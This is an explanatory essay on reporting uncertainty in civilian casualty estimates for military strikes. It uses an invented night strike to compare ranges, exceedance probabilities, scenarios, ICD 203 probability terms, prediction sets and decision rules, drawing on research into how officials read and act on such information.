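An officer who receives only an estimate of 12 casualties cannot tell how wrong it might be. Planning staff could add several kinds of information to the estimate, and each would reveal a different sort of error. Researchers have tested how people respond to some of these kinds of information, mostly outside targeting.

### One strike with three possible outcomes

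In this invented example, a force plans to bomb an enemy command post at night. Two civilian caretakers sleep in the building. Planners think there is an 80 percent chance that only the caretakers are in danger, which would mean 2 deaths. There is a 15 percent chance that a family of six is also at home next door, which would mean 8 deaths. There is a 5 percent chance that displaced families are sheltering in a warehouse behind the building, in which case 30 people would die. Any strike expected to kill more than 5 civilians needs approval from higher command.

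Suppose a strike has an 80 percent chance of killing 2 civilians, a 15 percent chance of killing 8 and a 5 percent chance of killing 30, and that it needs higher approval if the estimate is above 5. The most likely outcome is 2 deaths and the average is 4.3, so a report with either number would let the strike go ahead without higher approval. Yet the strike has a 20 percent chance of killing more than 5 civilians.

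| Form | What the commander might read |
|---|---|
| Range | 2 to 8 deaths, with a 95 percent chance that the true number is in this range |
| Chance of exceeding a limit | 20 percent chance of more than 5 deaths |
| Named scenarios | Caretakers only: 2. Family next door at home: 8. Displaced families in the warehouse: 30 |
| Confidence rating | Low, because nobody has looked inside the warehouse |
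| Age and source of each input | Aerial photographs: 11 days old. Number of residents: census of 2019 |
| Hazards left out | Passers-by, and any explosives stored in the command post |
| Record of past errors | Planners gave 40 earlier strikes a 20 percent chance of exceeding the limit, and 12 did |

### Ranges, limits and scenarios

Planners can produce a range by repeating the calculation with low and high values for the inputs they doubt, or by looking at how far off earlier estimates were. The range then shows how much an error in a measured quantity, such as the number of residents per floor, could change the estimate. But it may leave out the most important possibility. A range of 2 to 8 deaths is right 95 percent of the time but omits the 5 percent chance that the warehouse is crowded. The full range, 2 to 30, includes that case, but a reader who assumes the middle is most likely will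 expect about 16 deaths. Planners should therefore say how often they expect the range to be right and what could fall outside it.

Planners calculate the chance of exceeding a limit by adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes above it. This identifies strikes whose average is under the limit but which could easily exceed it. However, with a limit of 5, a strike that kills 6 people counts the same as one that kills 30. The result also depends heavily on where the limit is. If the limit is 8 instead of 5, the chance falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, although the strike is just as dangerous. Reporting the chance of exceeding two numbers, such as 5 and 20, would fix most of this.

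Analysts write named scenarios by asking what would have to be true for the estimate to be badly wrong. Scenarios reveal mistaken assumptions and give the commander specific things to check, such as whether a warehouse is occupied. They can also include the possibility that the building is not a military target ("the staff moved out last week and this is now an ordinary house"), which a casualty range leaves out because it takes the target as given. However, scenarios cover only what somebody thought of, and a commander may mistake a list of three for a complete one.

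### Confidence ratings and ICD 203

US intelligence agencies rate how likely an event is separately from how good the basis for that judgement is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive arose partly from the failure over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence estimate of October 2002 used confidence language without explaining it, according to a history by the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. The government's *IC Analytic Standards* web page dates the latest revision to June 2023.

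For likelihood, the 2015 text gives analysts seven terms, each with a numerical meaning (and one approved synonym):

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Both probabilities in the invented strike fall on the boundary between two terms. The 20 percent chance of exceeding the limit could be called "very unlikely" or "unlikely", and the 5 percent chance of 30 deaths could be called "very unlikely" or "almost no chance". A commander who reads "almost no chance" may well stop thinking about the warehouse.

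Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. One planner might estimate a 20 percent chance with high confidence after watching the street for a month, while another might give the same figure as a guess. A confidence rating shows a commander how weak the evidence is, but a single word such as "low" does not explain why.

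Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that a single confidence rating mixes up three things: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the judgement might change with more information. The last is particularly useful to a commander deciding whether to strike now or wait. Their example is the hunt for Osama bin Laden, in which one CIA official put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95 percent and another put it at 60 percent. In autumn 2010 President Obama asked for more intelligence. By the following spring the evidence was still circumstantial, but the agencies had run out of ways to get more and delay risked losing him, so Obama approved the raid.

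Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the three-part rating on 223 officials at the US National War College. The officials read about three hypothetical decisions, including a drone strike on someone who might or might not be a senior terrorist, and rated their support for gathering more information on a seven-point scale. When the analysts in the scenario agreed, average support was 5.19 if their view could still change and 4.31 if it probably wouldn't. When the analysts disagreed, support stayed above 5 in both cases. The officials had no special instruction in these ideas, so a staff could probably start using them without much training.

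### Old inputs, omitted hazards and past errors

Software can list the age and source of each input by copying them from the database. ODNI similarly asks analysts to consider the age of their information and whether it is still current. The software's list exposes outdated records, like the one that placed the Minab school inside a naval base, and shows when several inputs come from the same source. But a date is misleading if it records when somebody last saved the file instead of when somebody last looked at the building. New information can also be wrong, as when a phone count from the same morning misses phones with flat batteries.

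Staff can give the commander a list of hazards the estimate omits, starting with the method's exclusions and adding any evidence about the particular target. At Hawija, the list would have included the explosives in the factory. Commanders will soon stop reading the list if it is the same for every estimate, so staff should separate general exclusions, such as passers-by, from hazards they have a specific reason to expect. A list also doesn't show how much damage an omitted hazard could do, since "explosives not included" could mean broken windows or a ruined neighbourhood.

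A force has to compare earlier estimates with counts of the dead to produce a record of past errors, which is the best way to find out whether a tool or a planning team is regularly wrong in the same direction. In the invented record, planners gave 40 strikes a 20 percent chance of exceeding the limit. About 8 should have exceeded it, but 12 did. Even if their estimates were right, chance alone would produce 12 or more about one time in eleven, so the record suggests that the planners are too optimistic but does not prove it.

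Such a record can look much better than it should if nobody searched for bodies after most strikes. A short record is also weak evidence, as the uneventful strikes on bomb factories before Hawija showed, and a good record from strikes in villages may not help predict the results of strikes on apartment blocks.

### Words and numbers

Many intelligence officials prefer words to numbers for probabilities. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes a 2015 memorandum stating that the Defense Intelligence Agency "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. One common reason is that numbers make an analysis seem more rigorous than it was. Vague wording also lets analysts reinterpret a judgement after it turns out to be wrong.

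Readers often do not give probability words the meanings set out in ICD 203. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. When the sentences used words alone, agreement with ICD 203 averaged 32 percent. When the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", agreement rose to 66 percent. A link to the official table, or a pop-up with the range, helped much less.

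In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) thought this scoring too harsh. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent lost marks for being more precise than the official 55 to 80. When Mandel and Irwin removed that penalty, agreement was 51 percent for words alone and 82 percent for words with numbers in brackets. Both analyses support printing the numbers next to the words.

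Defining probability words by how people already use them would also help. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood such definitions better than the official American and British ones.

The order of the word and the number also matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a European food safety manual, describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what was possible. When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. For the invented strike, "20 percent chance (unlikely) of more than 5 deaths" would therefore be safer than putting the word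 first.

### Whether a range costs trust

Staff may worry that a commander who sees a range will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, people read a figure such as British unemployment. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Only the vague sentence reduced trust in the people who wrote the report.

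A later study in 12 countries, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), found much the same. The researchers told 10,519 people that about 17 percent of those aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source, whereas a vague caveat could lower both. In a second experiment, ranges had similarly little effect on trust in forecasts of deaths, which are more like casualty estimates than statistics about the present are.

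These results support replacing a general warning such as "estimates are subject to uncertainty" with numbers. But keeping a reader's trust is only useful if the reader also takes in the range, and readers may not. In another experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people found the number. They seemed to notice that there was a range without paying much attention to its size. If commanders do the same, "2 to 8" and "2 to 30" will make a similar impression, which is a reason to add the chance of exceeding the limit. All these participants were members of the public reading about statistics, so officers who use ranges every week may do better.

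### Prediction sets

A prediction set gives several possible answers together with a stated error rate. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses past cases with known answers. Suppose software has estimated the number of people in each of 19 buildings, and observers have then counted them. Staff rank the errors from smallest to largest. For a range that should be right at least 90 percent of the time, they take the 18th error (0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18). If that error is 14 people and the software estimates 5 people in a new building, the range is 0 to 19.

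When the answer is a category, such as a type of object, the software applies the same kind of test and lists every category that fits well enough. A list of several categories indicates more uncertainty than a list of one. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a lower error rate tends to require a larger set. For example, a range of 0 to 60 people might be right 99 percent of the time but too wide to be of much use.

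*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets on 450 people. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, to identify the emotion in an online comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some people had no help, some always saw the software's top three answers, and some saw a prediction set whose size varied. The set and the list of three had the same error rate. People with the sets were more accurate on all three tasks, but not consistently faster. On the comments, they were right 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for people with the list of three. Where the software was particularly bad at recognising an object, its advice tended to make people less accurate than they were alone.

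The benefit may also depend on how hard the task is. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) found that prediction sets were no better than simpler displays on easy images, and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat with images unlike the software's training images, especially when the set was small. This is mildly promising for targeting, where unfamiliar cases are common.

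The stated error rate is easy to misread because, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, it holds on average over many cases, not for the case in front of the user. In the Gaza example where a quarter of the buildings hold 20 people and the rest are empty, a range of 0 to 10 would be right for 75 percent of buildings and wrong for every crowded one. The error rate also holds only if the new case resembles the old ones. Counts made before an evacuation are a poor guide to the buildings afterwards, as is a random sample of buildings to those that a wanted person has just entered.

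A planner may also have information the software lacks. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes combining a person's set of possible answers with the software's. In the invented strike, a planner who had heard about displaced families could add 30 deaths as a possible outcome to a set whose highest figure was 8. But any such system needs reliable counts from past cases, and militaries have rarely collected them.

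### When nobody can defend a probability

Suppose one planner thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the warehouse is full of people, and another thinks 20 percent. If the probability for the family next door stays at 15 percent, the average number of deaths is 3.2 on the first view (0.84 × 2 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.01 × 30) and 8.5 on the second (0.65 × 2 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.2 × 30). The chance of exceeding the limit ranges from 16 to 35 percent. No single average is defensible here, and whether the strike needs higher approval would depend on which planner wrote the report.

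Planners can ask how likely the worst case would have to be to change the decision. The average number of deaths exceeds 5 when the chance of a full warehouse is above 7.5 percent, so they need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below that figure. If they can't, they could look for a plan that works tolerably well whoever is right.

For example, the force could strike at noon. Four civilian staff would then be in the command post, but most of the people who sleep nearby would be out.

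| Civilian deaths | Strike at night | Strike at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else nearby | 2 | 4 |
| Family lives next door | 8 | 5 |
| Displaced families use the warehouse | 30 | 9 |
| Average, if the chances are 80, 15 and 5 percent | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Average, if the warehouse chance is anywhere from 1 to 20 percent | 3.2 to 8.5 | 4.2 to 5.2 |

With the original probabilities, the night strike looks very slightly better. But it stays better only if the chance of a full warehouse is below about 5.4 percent, and the noon strike is much less sensitive to that guess.

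Decision theorists have rules for choosing when there are no usable probabilities. The simplest is to pick the plan with the least bad worst case, which here is noon (9 deaths instead of 30). Hullman and colleagues note that prediction sets suit this kind of reasoning, since they list possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each plan with the best one for the same circumstances and picks the plan whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Striking at night could kill up to 21 more people than striking at noon, while striking at noon could kill at most 2 more than striking at night, so this rule also selects noon.

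Neither rule's recommendation would change if the chance of a full warehouse were one in a million, so both are poor choices when planners have even a rough idea of the odds. The table also assumes that the two strikes have the same military value. If the enemy commander is likely to leave at dawn, the staff must weigh that against the lives saved, and no decision rule determines how much weight each should get.

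A staff could fill in a table like this in a few minutes, but more elaborate methods take far longer. In robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, analysts run a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions to find the conditions in which a plan fails. A drone crew following a car would have no time for this, but it could help a headquarters choose default weapons for attacks on bomb factories, months before anyone proposes a particular factory. In adaptive planning, another approach, people agree in advance which signs would make them change the plan. A commander with only minutes to decide can do little more than apply rules prepared earlier.

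### Would commanders freeze, or take no notice?

One objection to reporting uncertainty is that it will leave commanders unable to act. In a relevant experiment, Friedman and colleagues gave 208 security officials, most of them military officers, hypothetical decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Some officials saw probabilities in words and others saw percentages. Those who saw percentages were more willing to wait for more information, but their support for acting was only 0.10 lower on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

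The effect was larger in a second group of 199 officials, who considered only a hostage rescue. Support for acting fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with percentages, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The average official still leaned towards acting, so the percentages seem to have made officials more cautious without paralysing them. But the experiment compared words with single percentages, so it doesn't show how officers would react to a range.

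Caution can also do harm. If soldiers are under fire from a house, they may be killed in the hour it takes to get a better estimate. The officials at the War College became less willing to wait when they learned that waiting would give them little new information, so a report should include whether a check is possible and how long it would take.

The opposite worry is that busy commanders will ignore the range and read only the number in the middle. This is plausible given the finding that people barely react to the width of a range. But participants in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues did use sets that varied in size, perhaps because a set of one answer and a set of four call for obviously different decisions. A casualty report could aim for the same effect by putting the chance of exceeding the limit first and leaving the single estimate out of the headline.

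### Would ranges make bad estimates respectable?

Attaching a probability to a guess can make it look scientific. The experiments give this objection some support, mainly as it applies to the people who produce the numbers. When Friedman and colleagues also asked officials to estimate probabilities themselves, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who answered in words. The effect was strongest among the least accurate officials.

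The overconfidence can be large. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty countries. Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. If the planners of the invented strike were similarly overconfident, and their "5 percent" for the warehouse should have been 15 percent, the average would be 7.1 deaths instead of 4.3.

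These were quick answers to survey questions, and careful analysis may do better. The same article cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence office were too cautious. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. So planners' probabilities are probably unreliable at first, but there is reason to think training and feedback could improve them.

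Leaving out the probabilities would not improve the estimate. An unsupported "2" is as much a guess as an unsupported "2 to 8", and is harder to prove wrong. Also, if the file records a 20 percent chance of exceeding the limit, the commander cannot easily claim later that nobody foresaw it. That could make commanders more careful, but it could also tempt staff to keep such figures out of the file.

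The objection is strongest when the range does not account for the source of the error. If the command post is really a school, an estimate of "2 to 8" is worthless, and because it looks careful, it could discourage anyone from checking again. Staff should therefore state what the range assumes and be free to write "unknown" when they have no basis for a number.

### Rules that tie a warning to an action

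Commanders can pass over a warning that does not require them to act, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. A force could instead decide in advance what must happen when a particular warning appears. For example, if nobody has looked at a building for 90 days, someone would have to obtain a new image before the strike. If analysts have detected explosives but do not know the quantity, planners would have to assume it is large. If the chance of exceeding the casualty limit is above 10 percent, someone would have to check the scenario in which the most people would die. ODNI already asks analysts to name indicators that would change their judgement, and rules like these would attach an instruction to each one.

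In the invented strike, the third rule would require checking the warehouse. If it were empty, the chance of exceeding the limit would fall only from 20 to 16 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.95), so the rule would also require checking whether the family next door was home. If the family were away too, the estimate would be 2 deaths and the strike could go ahead. Based on the planners' probabilities, there is an 80 percent chance of that outcome. Otherwise, the force would have to change the plan or abandon it.

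The rule must require a check that can find people. Aerial video often misses people inside buildings, so officers could comply with the rule by using video and still learn almost nothing about whether anyone was in the warehouse. They would usually learn more from a telephone call or a local observer.

Rules that only send a decision to a higher officer may also change little. The US cut-off value worked this way, and one general recalled that his superior approved every request he made. A senior officer who sees the same file lacks the new facts that a check would provide.

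Each rule also creates work, and commanders under pressure will probably waive one that stops most targets. A force should therefore test a proposed threshold on old target files before adopting it. Troops under fire need an exception, but the force could require the officer who uses it to record the reason. Those records would show whether exceptions were becoming routine.

Staff may also adjust their estimates to avoid a rule. A planner who knows that 10 percent triggers a check has a reason to write 9 percent. At Hawija, planners reworked the strike until its estimate fitted a limit of zero. Rules based on facts are harder to get around than rules based on judgement, because a planner can lower a probability estimate more easily than change the date somebody last looked at the building.
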